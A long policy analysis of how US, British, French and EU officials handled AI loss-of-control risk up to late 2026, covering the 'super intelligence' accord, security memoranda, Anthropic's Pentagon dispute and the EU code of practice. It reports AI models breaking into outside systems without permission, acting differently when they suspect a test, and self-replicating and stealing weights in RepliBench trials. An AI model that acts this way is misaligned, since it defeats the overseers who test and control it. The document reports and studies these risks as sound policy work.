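On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that he ordered federal agencies to adopt in place of "artificial intelligence" the same day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed that companies which train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

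1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
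4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this and hears from the internal teams and the auditors.

The structure resembles how banks check their own risk controls. The text includes more of the researchers' argument than Memorandum 11 does. It uses "alignment" as the researchers do, to mean a property of models that someone has to monitor. It also applies to private companies and starts during training, so it would cover an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face attack. Trump published it on his social network. He had kept the August framework for early access to models private, and on 9 September a group of advocates had urged him to release that framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

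The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

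The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, the board committee may be the most useful of the four layers, because it would give the safety team someone to tell besides the executives. Selsam's objection applies more strongly to the outside audit. An auditor can confirm that a company has monitoring and responds to its alarms, but this is of limited use if the model can avoid setting them off.

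### Objections to the argument

Some critics say the evidence still comes from artificial tests. The incidents did all begin in tests, and some observers noted that people had disabled some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. How a model behaves when told to hack as well as it can, with its protections off, is a poor guide to how it behaves in an office. Selsam concedes that basic precautions could have prevented the attacks. But the models had no permission to attack those targets, and the Anthropic model that filed visa applications with the State Department was doing clerical work, although that too began as an exercise.

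A staged test may exaggerate the danger by tempting a model to misbehave, or conceal it because the model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. Coxon said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models' awareness of being tested is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". The remedy for both problems is more evidence from ordinary use, but the companies hold nearly all of it.

Other critics point out that the companies gain from the alarm. Warning that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Analysts and former government evaluators said the two companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

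The charge fits some of the speakers poorly. Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of his shares, although he still owns a stake in OpenAI. Pachocki asked for slowdowns and compulsory standards, which could cost his employer a great deal. Anthropic also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked share prospectus, but that is weak evidence of sincerity, because companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The best answer is to rely on facts that outsiders can check, such as Hugging Face's own records. The critics have a stronger case about who sets the terms, because under the accord companies design their own controls and hire the auditors who assess them.

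The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the premise about capability, arguing in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI aren't able to create superintelligent AI. Selsam agrees that today's models have serious limits, since they need enormous amounts of data to become competent and learn only superficially once training ends. But neither limit kept OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face. Pachocki answers that AI only has to surpass people at enough things, not everything, to be very dangerous. Newport's objection therefore counts much more against predictions of extinction than against the possibility that a rogue system does serious but repairable damage.

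For officials, the most practical objection is that "loss of control" is too vague to assign to an agency. The phrase can cover anything from a chatbot ignoring an instruction to the end of humanity, and no agency can write a budget request for both. But an agency could collect evidence without settling how likely the worst case is, just as aviation regulators collect reports of near misses without predicting the next crash. It could count the times that models enter systems without permission, resist shutdown or deceive their operators, and ask how much of a company's AI research goes ahead without human review. A 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal already defines several of these.

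That answer works for warning signs. An agency could start recording them long before it could certify a model as safe, because there is no agreed test for whether a model would keep good values when it believed nobody was watching.

### Official action by December 2026

Officials went furthest in addressing loss of control in the AI systems the government buys for its own use. The White House defined steerability and controllability for those systems, told agencies to prioritize research on both, and set deadlines for test methods. Congress separately ordered a Pentagon committee to plan for keeping humans in control of more advanced AI.

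For models inside private companies, the administration repeated part of the warning and assigned some of the work to the Super Intelligence Force, but did not define the danger. It also responded less forcefully to loss of control than to cyberattacks. In June it had used export controls to make a company withdraw its models, but it took no comparable step after the Hugging Face attack.

Trump has dismissed warnings of extinction, but he has accepted that models can get into computer systems in ways their makers didn't intend. His remedy was for companies to find and fix such problems. Neither his memorandum nor the accord's four layers cover what should happen if a company finds a problem it doesn't know how to fix.

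## What security officials left out

If a company can't fix a problem with a model, the simplest remedy is to stop building it. Since 2023, researchers have asked governments to order such a stop, but no federal law or presidential order has required one.

An idea may be missing from current policy because officials never adopted it, or because they adopted it and later removed it. They may also have brought it back under another name, which a search for the original wording would miss. Five American cases fall roughly into these groups.

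| Idea | Who put it forward, and how | Last official US text that contains it | Reason on record for leaving it out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing or slowing development | Researchers and executives, in open letters and public statements | None; the Sanders-Casar bill has not passed | China would benefit | Never taken up |
| Licensing | Sam Altman and others, in Senate testimony | None that uses the word | It would burden innovation | Partly returned under another name |
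| Human extinction | Researchers, in a public statement, testimony and a commissioned study | A 2022 law on catastrophic risks, which covers emerging technologies in general | The warnings are exaggerated | Never taken up for AI; officials adopted a related word |
| Bias and civil rights | Academics and advocates, through Biden's science office | National Security Memorandum 25, October 2024 | "Ideological mandates" slowed adoption | Taken up, then removed |
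| Company limits on military use | Anthropic, in its contract terms | Its Pentagon agreement of July 2025 | A supplier shouldn't overrule the chain of command | Taken up, then removed; parts survive as the government's own rules |

### Pausing or slowing development

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter. It asked labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, wanted a pause that covered all the key developers and that outsiders could verify, but they didn't explain how anyone would verify it.

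Government officials don't have to answer an open letter. Bengio and Russell had a better way to reach them that July, when they testified before the Senate, but they concentrated on other requests.

The idea had far more powerful supporters by September 2026. Dario Amodei proposed a three-step plan to pace development and gain time to manage the risks, and Musk and Altman immediately endorsed it, according to The New Daily's *Trump* (2026). Altman had not signed the 2023 letter. Also in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar included a pause in a bill that would also ban superintelligence.

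Trump answered that "the only one that is happy about it is China". Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) connects this to the administration's wider view of security. If American technological primacy is a national security imperative, officials can reject any slowdown as strategically dangerous. That objection would apply equally to a careful American pause and a crude one, so better drafting was unlikely to help. It is much weaker against a pause that China also joins.

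### Licensing

The licensing plan that Altman proposed to senators in May 2023 would also have let a new agency revoke licences. Neither Congress nor Biden adopted it. By May 2025 Altman, its best-known supporter, had changed position, telling the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

Trump's stated reasons have been consistent. In a December 2025 order, he described Biden's approach as an "attempt to paralyze this industry", although Biden had never required licences. He opened his June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register, by refusing to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation".

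That same month his administration reviewed models before release and used export controls to take two off the market. In *The Flood*, Leicht called the result "a licensing regime by executive fiat". He thought it was draconian at times but lax whenever politicians lost interest or labs used their best models only in-house.

The comparison to licensing is about half right. A licensing system has an official who reviews a product, published criteria, and a legal penalty for proceeding without permission. The 2026 practice has the review and, through export controls, sometimes the penalty. But it has no published criteria, and a developer that has cooperated gets no licence to show the next official who objects.

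Senator Elizabeth Warren, by contrast, attacked the system as too lenient. She wrote that voluntary review gives companies a "free pass at the expense of Americans' safety and security", according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. Her complaint and Leicht's can both be right, because officials have enough discretion to be severe with one company and let the next one through.

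### Extinction and "super intelligence"

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Senators heard the argument that summer, and Gladstone AI repeated it in its study for the State Department, but presidents left it out of their orders on AI.

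The closest equivalent in federal law predates the statement. In December 2022, Congress told officials to assess catastrophic and existential risks, and defined an existential risk as one that could result in human extinction. The law lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and threats from emerging technologies. RAND's 2024 assessment under that law included AI among six hazards. Extinction was therefore an acceptable subject for disaster planners, at least when listed with hazards such as asteroids, before it became controversial in AI policy.

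Trump's position seemed to change completely in September 2026.

| Date | What Trump did |
|---|---|
| 13 September | Blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI |
| 14 September | Wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres |
| 22 September | Told the UN that US documents would call AI "super intelligence" |
| 29 September | Discussed AI risks with technology leaders, then signed the renaming order and the industry accord |
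| 8 October | Called anyone who still says "artificial intelligence" "THE ENEMY" |

The first post followed extinction warnings from two Anthropic researchers, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). In the second, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already had criminal and regulatory power over the companies and had used it to stop Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which he didn't identify.

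At the UN, Trump said that the word "artificial" made AI sound fake. *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also promised to encourage the technology and rejected global control of it. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order to agencies mentions no other consultation.

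Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026) reported that Trump signed the order hours after having lunch with nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand AI amid calls to rein it in.

Researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that Trump's order keeps the existing legal definition of AI. This covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The researchers worry about objectives that no human defined, so the definition leaves out the central part of their argument.

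Adopting a word counts as uptake only if officials also adopt some of the argument behind it, such as a way to tell dangerous systems from ordinary ones, a claim about what causes the danger, or a duty to do something about it. The renaming order contains none of these. The accord Trump signed that day is better evidence of uptake, because in it companies agreed to monitor their models' alignment. So is Memorandum 11, which required systems to be steerable and controllable, though it never used the word "alignment".

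The new name could make the researchers' argument harder to express. If federal documents call ordinary software "super intelligence", a bill to ban superintelligence would sound like a ban on all AI. Counting the term in government records would also wrongly suggest a surge of interest in superintelligence.

A new definition could change this. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose one to Congress. Wiley expected it to build on a speech Kratsios gave the UN Security Council in September, in which he opposed new international bodies that might constrain innovation. The speech gives little reason to expect a definition that singles out dangerous systems.

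The Justice Department told its staff to use the new term in court filings "when appropriate", according to *Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ is ‘the enemy’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump didn't say what would happen to people who used "artificial intelligence". The White House website itself used the term for a time, and Axios found it on some of the site's pages.

### Bias and civil rights in Memorandum 25

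The National Security Council wrote the national security memorandum that Biden's 2023 order on AI had called for, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. Biden signed it on 24 October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) repeatedly lists civil rights and privacy next to safety. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that responsible development "includes ensuring that AI systems are free of bias and discrimination", according to GZERO Media (2024).

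The detailed rules were in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). In it, officials recommended the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which Suresh Venkatasubramanian had co-written, as a source of further good practice. This is a documented path from academics concerned about present-day harms to rules for the military and intelligence agencies.

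The framework banned some uses outright, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or inferring someone's religion from biometric data alone. For other high-impact uses, such as classifying a person as a suspected terrorist, agencies had to:

- assess the expected benefits and risks, and not use the system if the risks were greater
- test it in realistic conditions
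- get an independent evaluation where practicable
- check whether its accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups
- make sure that people oversaw its decisions

Agencies had 180 days to start, a deadline that fell in late April 2025, three months into Trump's term. It is uncertain how far they followed these rules.

Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum and its associated guidance in June 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) said the memorandum had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates" but did not list them. Biden's officials had used "bias" to mean unequal accuracy or treatment across groups, whereas Trump's memorandum prohibits "ideological bias", which his administration uses to mean political slant in a model's answers.

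The public text of Trump's memorandum omits some rules from Biden's framework that had little to do with ideology. The framework prohibited agencies from removing the human "in the loop" for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It also required trained people to oversee AI estimates of civilian casualties, and its list of high-impact uses included malicious software that lets AI rewrite code and spread on its own. The nuclear rule still has support in US law, because Congress endorsed a very similar principle in the defence act for 2025.

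EPIC, the privacy group, objected that the new memorandum had no comparable framework. It also noted that the text refers to the privacy of "American citizens", while constitutional protections extend to noncitizens in the United States. Both criticisms of the memorandum are correct, but a later policy may have restored some procedures. Trump gave officials until 3 September to write a new policy on AI in national security systems, and told them to keep it consistent, where appropriate, with the rules for civilian agencies. Those rules still require testing, impact assessments and human oversight for high-impact uses.

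### The US AI Safety Institute's new name

In Memorandum 25, Biden had made the AI Safety Institute the main government contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. Its tests were to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, "system autonomy" and, where appropriate, risks such as discrimination and threats to free expression.

In March 2025, before the institute was renamed, Wired reported that the institute's parent agency had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to outside research partners and had asked them to reduce ideological bias.

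In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, four months after Britain renamed its own. He said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Autonomy and discrimination were no longer listed. Lutnick also gave the centre new tasks, including checking foreign AI systems for back doors and opposing burdensome regulation abroad.

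The centre continued much of its earlier work. It remained the industry's main contact and kept testing models under its agreements with companies. The tests for biological and cyber dangers are the clearest case of an idea returning under another name, because officials kept them after dropping the word "safety".

The word "demonstrable" was a more important change than the word "standards". In June 2025 it tended to exclude loss of control, because researchers had little evidence of that risk outside staged experiments. It could cover loss of control after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Lutnick's list gave only examples, so the centre could probably test for autonomy again without a new mandate.

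### Anthropic's limits on military use

In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Through those terms, Anthropic put safety limits into a government contract without first persuading a committee to recommend them, an option few researchers have.

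In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its two limits, which barred using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without people. Amodei argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons, and that surveillance law was out of date because agencies can legally buy detailed records about Americans and AI can now combine them on a huge scale. The Pentagon replied that it didn't plan to use the models in either way, but that a company couldn't decide how the armed forces used its product.

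On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington let a related designation stand while the case continued.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on the night of Trump's order. The company accepted all lawful uses of its AI and said the agreement contained similar limits, which it tied to existing law and Pentagon policy. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, not including Anthropic, to put their AI on classified networks.

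Memorandum 11 followed in June and requires that no company be able to disable a system the military depends on. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* called this the most striking provision, because a company could no longer withdraw a deployed model on its own.

The rule is narrower than the dispute was. It covers switches that turn a system off, not contract terms that forbid a use, so an agency could still agree to such a term. But in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements. Few suppliers are likely to ask for a term forbidding a use, because a company that repeatedly resists those requirements can lose the government's business.

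Parts of Anthropic's position remain in the same memorandum, in which Trump required military AI to be reliable and banned unlawful surveillance. The government now decides whether it has met those conditions. The ban also doesn't address Amodei's concern that too much surveillance is lawful.

### Useful ideas removed, or weak ones filtered out?

EPIC believes the government threw away safeguards it needed, while the administration believes it removed vague or political demands that slowed the armed forces down. Each view fits some of the cases better than others.

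The administration has a good argument against the pause proposed in 2023. Six months was an arbitrary period, and officials couldn't have enforced the pause because nobody knew how to verify it. Forecasts of extinction are also hard to turn into a task for an agency. The administration also has a democratic argument against letting companies limit how the military uses their models. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a military that depended on several suppliers would have to follow several companies' rules. This argument would be stronger if Congress had passed its own limits on autonomous weapons and bulk surveillance.

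EPIC's reading fits Memorandum 25 better. Trump's officials gave one general reason for removing many specific rules, and that reason doesn't apply to the ones on nuclear weapons or casualty estimates. It doesn't clearly apply to the checks on demographic groups either. If a system that identifies suspects makes more mistakes with some groups than others, it will send soldiers after the wrong people, which is a failure of reliability by the administration's own standard. The administration could fairly reply that Biden's framework added a lot of paperwork and that agencies should catch such errors in ordinary testing, but then the new testing methods should mention those errors.

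With licensing, officials rejected an idea, then needed something like it in June 2026 and fell back on export controls.

Outside groups also filter proposals. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented a nearly 300-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Leicht describes the draft as a national version of the most ambitious state laws, with added powers and funding for the renamed institute. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours stronger safety rules, rejected that trade and ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht liked the draft and thought the campaign would discourage other politicians from attempting a compromise, but he conceded that the bill would probably never have passed.

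## Britain, France and the European Union

Researchers, often the same ones, also took their arguments to London, Paris and Brussels. Within two years Yoshua Bengio testified to the US Senate, joined a British advisory board and helped to write a European code of practice. The officials these researchers spoke to had different powers. Britain could hire researchers and spend money quickly. France had a powerful security secretariat attached to the prime minister's office. The European Union can decide what companies may sell in its market, but it can't make national security policy for its members.

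### Britain's taskforce

In June 2023 the British government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead its £100 million AI taskforce. Ministers knew he took loss of control seriously, because two months earlier he had warned in the Financial Times that companies were racing to build "God-like AI" without knowing how to make it safe.

By September the body had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. Hogarth recruited Yarin Gal from Oxford and David Krueger from Cambridge, and then Jade Leung from OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving of Google DeepMind joined later. Leung became chief technology officer of the institute that grew out of the taskforce, and Irving became its chief scientist. In those jobs they ran the government's own tests.

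The advisory board was more unusual because it put Bengio and Paul Christiano, who later joined the US institute, alongside Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Other members included Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser, and Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Researchers who had developed arguments about alignment could therefore explain them to the head of GCHQ in person, whereas in Washington such arguments usually reached an intelligence chief through several intermediaries, if at all. The membership list shows that these people had contact, but not who persuaded whom.

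### The Bletchley Declaration

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a declaration that traced the risks to deliberate misuse or to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration uses "alignment" in the researchers' technical sense, which American presidents have avoided in their orders.

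The declaration imposed no obligations. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called it a jumble of "commonplace platitudes", which is a fair judgment of what governments promised. But EU lawmakers soon copied the phrase about control into the AI Act.

Britain also turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. Its original remit covered hostile use, harms to society, the security of AI systems, and loss of control. A year later, Ilott and Leung recalled in *Our First Year* the summit's warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and a warning from Britain's cyber agency about more frequent cyberattacks.

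### From Safety to Security

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The announcement came three days after an AI summit in Paris (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*). Sixty countries signed a declaration on "inclusive" AI at the summit, but Britain and the United States refused (Chatham House, *After Paris*, 2025). The British government complained that the declaration did not address national security enough.

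In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute's new name better reflected its focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. All of these examples involve hostile use of AI. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government announced the new name and a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. According to UKAuthority, the institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess frontier AI.

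One objection was that the institute had dropped much of its concern for people whom AI already treats unfairly, since the government said it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). The AI Now Institute objected to the partnership with the defence laboratory, which it saw as a turn toward using frontier AI in defence and national security. It argued that such systems are themselves a security risk because attackers can exploit them.

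The government also announced an agreement with Anthropic that day, on ways AI could help the economy. The institute tests Anthropic's models, so one part of the government was seeking cooperation from a company that another part was supposed to examine. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who had hosted the Bletchley summit, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The committee that vets former ministers' jobs considered the risks of his appointment and mentioned the February agreement in the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. None of this shows that the institute softened a test, but it depends on companies' goodwill for access, so it can't easily risk offending them.

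Kyle said in the announcement that the institute's work "won't change", UKAuthority reported. Hogarth, who by then chaired the institute, went further, saying its "focus from the start has been on security", Sims reported in a security trade magazine. The 2023 advisory board is evidence for Hogarth's claim, but the founding remit supports it only partly because it included harms to society.

The institute's later work is better evidence than either statement. Two months after the change of name, it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers without permission. The best model succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 kinds of task when it had ten attempts at each. It could rent computing power and steal weights from a poorly guarded system, but it struggled to pass identity checks and keep its copies running. In July 2025 the institute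 launched the Alignment Project, which offered researchers £15 million with help from other governments, companies and charities. A report in December 2025 found that success rates on the institute's self-replication tests had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years.

The institute kept its work on loss of control and gave up much of its work on bias. The critics were right that its scope narrowed, but Kyle's list is misleading about what survived. The mismatch is a risk for the researchers, because a future minister could cut alignment research and truthfully say that it was never among the stated reasons for the new name.

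### MI5 and the defence strategies

In October 2025 the director general of MI5, Ken McCallum, discussed the risk from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" in his annual speech on threats. He said he was not forecasting a Hollywood film scenario and that AI might never "mean" people harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. He said MI5, GCHQ and the AI Security Institute were considering the risk.

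McCallum's remarks are a rare case of a security chief stating the researchers' premise without attaching a foreign enemy to it. In his version, a system only has to act outside human control to be a risk, even if it has no hostile intentions. But the remarks were a few sentences in a speech mostly about Russia, China, Iran and terrorism. He announced no duty, budget or deadline, so they count as repetition of the premise by an unusually senior official.

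Four months earlier the government had published two long strategies with a different main concern, that Britain would have too little AI. The Strategic Defence Review called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027, at a cost of about £1 billion, that would use AI to connect sensors, weapons and decision-makers. It also recommended spending at least a tenth of the equipment budget on new technologies. The National Security Strategy presented frontier AI mainly as a source of national power in which Britain needed its own capabilities.

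### The institute's warnings in 2026

In late November 2026 the AI Security Institute's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) addressed the feedback loop that Christiano and others had described, in which AI companies use their models to build the next ones. The directors wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than anyone's ability to control it. They found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

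Burnham read part of this to a parliamentary committee the next day. The path from technical staff to a head of government was one of the shortest documented in this history, and it was possible because the staff already worked for the state.

The institute soon published some of its reasons in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), which reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model didn't necessarily believe it was being tested, and a model may not behave differently even if it suspects a test. But the finding supports Kokotajlo and Selsam's warnings about such tests, and it comes from a government body with no models to sell or shares to promote.

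*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out Burnham's response. He created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and called for international agreement on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
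- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Only the last is about hostile use. The first restates the steerability and controllability of Trump's Memorandum 11, but applies them to all AI, not just the systems security agencies buy. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this basis during Britain's 2027 presidency.

The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so the money is harder to assign to one danger. A cyberattack had just forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline, and Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools.

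### Why Britain has no frontier AI law

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but it hasn't introduced them. In September 2026 a Foreign Office minister answered a question about superintelligence by saying that existing regulators would oversee most AI "at the point of use" (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). This approach works for software that reads medical scans but does little about a model that breaks out of a test before anyone uses it.

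According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacks the power and data centres to build it and copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

John Buyers, a technology lawyer, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban. Copyright also depends on where the copying happens. Getty Images had to abandon the training claim in its London lawsuit against Stability AI because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Neither Britain's electricity supply nor its copyright law will prevent a model trained in Texas from attacking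 a British ministry.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have more legal force. It would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and extend the rules to data centres. These duties would apply to the likely victims of an attack, and the government has not proposed a similar duty for the companies that build AI models.

### INESIA and the French security secretariat

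France set up its own institute for evaluating AI and its security, INESIA, on 31 January 2025, days before the Paris summit. It brings together four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory, and a group of digital experts in the civil service. The secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN) steers it on the prime minister's behalf, together with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate.

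The SGDSN prepares the meetings at which the president decides defence policy. It oversees ANSSI and Viginum, the service that detects foreign manipulation of online debate, and administers France's rules on classified information. British ministers put their institute in a civilian science department and invited the security services onto its board. France took roughly the opposite approach, placing its institute under the SGDSN and bringing in civilian bodies.

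France staffs INESIA mostly with people it already employs. The government created no new legal entity, so INESIA works through the engineers and researchers of its four members. They know about cryptography, measurement and machine learning, and few have worked at a frontier lab, so critics have less reason to be suspicious of them. But they also have less experience building frontier models, and INESIA has no obvious senior post for someone like Leung or Irving.

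Secrecy probably has both benefits and drawbacks. ANSSI investigates real attacks, and officials with security clearance can compare what a model does in a test with what hostile states are doing. But working closely with security agencies also makes it harder for outsiders to see results. The British institute regularly publishes its tests in detail, so people in other countries can cite its findings. INESIA has had a much lower public profile, which could mean either that it has found little or that it has disclosed little.

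INESIA's priorities follow from who is in charge of it. Agencies under the SGDSN already handle cyberattacks and manipulation: ANSSI defends networks, and Viginum looks for foreign propaganda. The economy ministry wants French AI companies to grow. No agency has similar responsibility for a model that escapes its developer. INESIA's remit includes "systemic risks" to national security, which is broad enough to cover loss of control, but its founding announcement did not make that a priority.

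France's commission on AI, which reported in March 2024, included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent critic of warnings about extinction, and Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral. A government taking advice from them had little reason to put loss of control at the centre of a new institute. The Paris summit likewise focused mainly on investment and public benefit, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it a missed opportunity.

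### How loss of control entered EU product law

Under the EU treaties, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State", so the AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion covers a drone's targeting software, for example. The Act still applies to a chatbot on general sale if an army also subscribes to it, but it doesn't govern the army's use of it.

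The European Union had to rely on its powers over the single market to regulate AI. Lifts and toys must meet safety standards before they can be sold in Europe, and in 2021 the European Commission proposed similar rules for AI in uses such as hiring and medical equipment. The proposal was poorly suited to models that could perform a wide range of tasks. Lawmakers added rules for these models in negotiations that ended in December 2023, about five weeks after the Bletchley summit.

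In recital 110 of the Act's preamble, lawmakers list the dangers that "international approaches" have identified, including models that copy themselves or train other models. They also repeat the Bletchley phrase about unintended issues of control word for word. That repetition is stronger evidence of borrowing than the similar wording in *Frontier AI Regulation* and Biden's order, because the phrase is unusual, the Bletchley text is known to be earlier, and the lawmakers refer to an international source.

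In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the EU AI Act's proposed binding duties for foundation models with codes of conduct. The AI company Mistral lobbied for the same change, with help from its adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister. The final law kept the duties and used a code to explain how companies could meet them.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Act defines systemic risk partly by the effects on public health, safety and "public security", and this definition brought a security argument into a law about markets. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect it from theft.

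The code of practice came out in July 2025. It names four risks that every signatory must assess for such a model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- help with cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed among the possible causes. Under the code, a company has to decide in advance what level of each risk it would accept, and must not release a model that exceeds that level.

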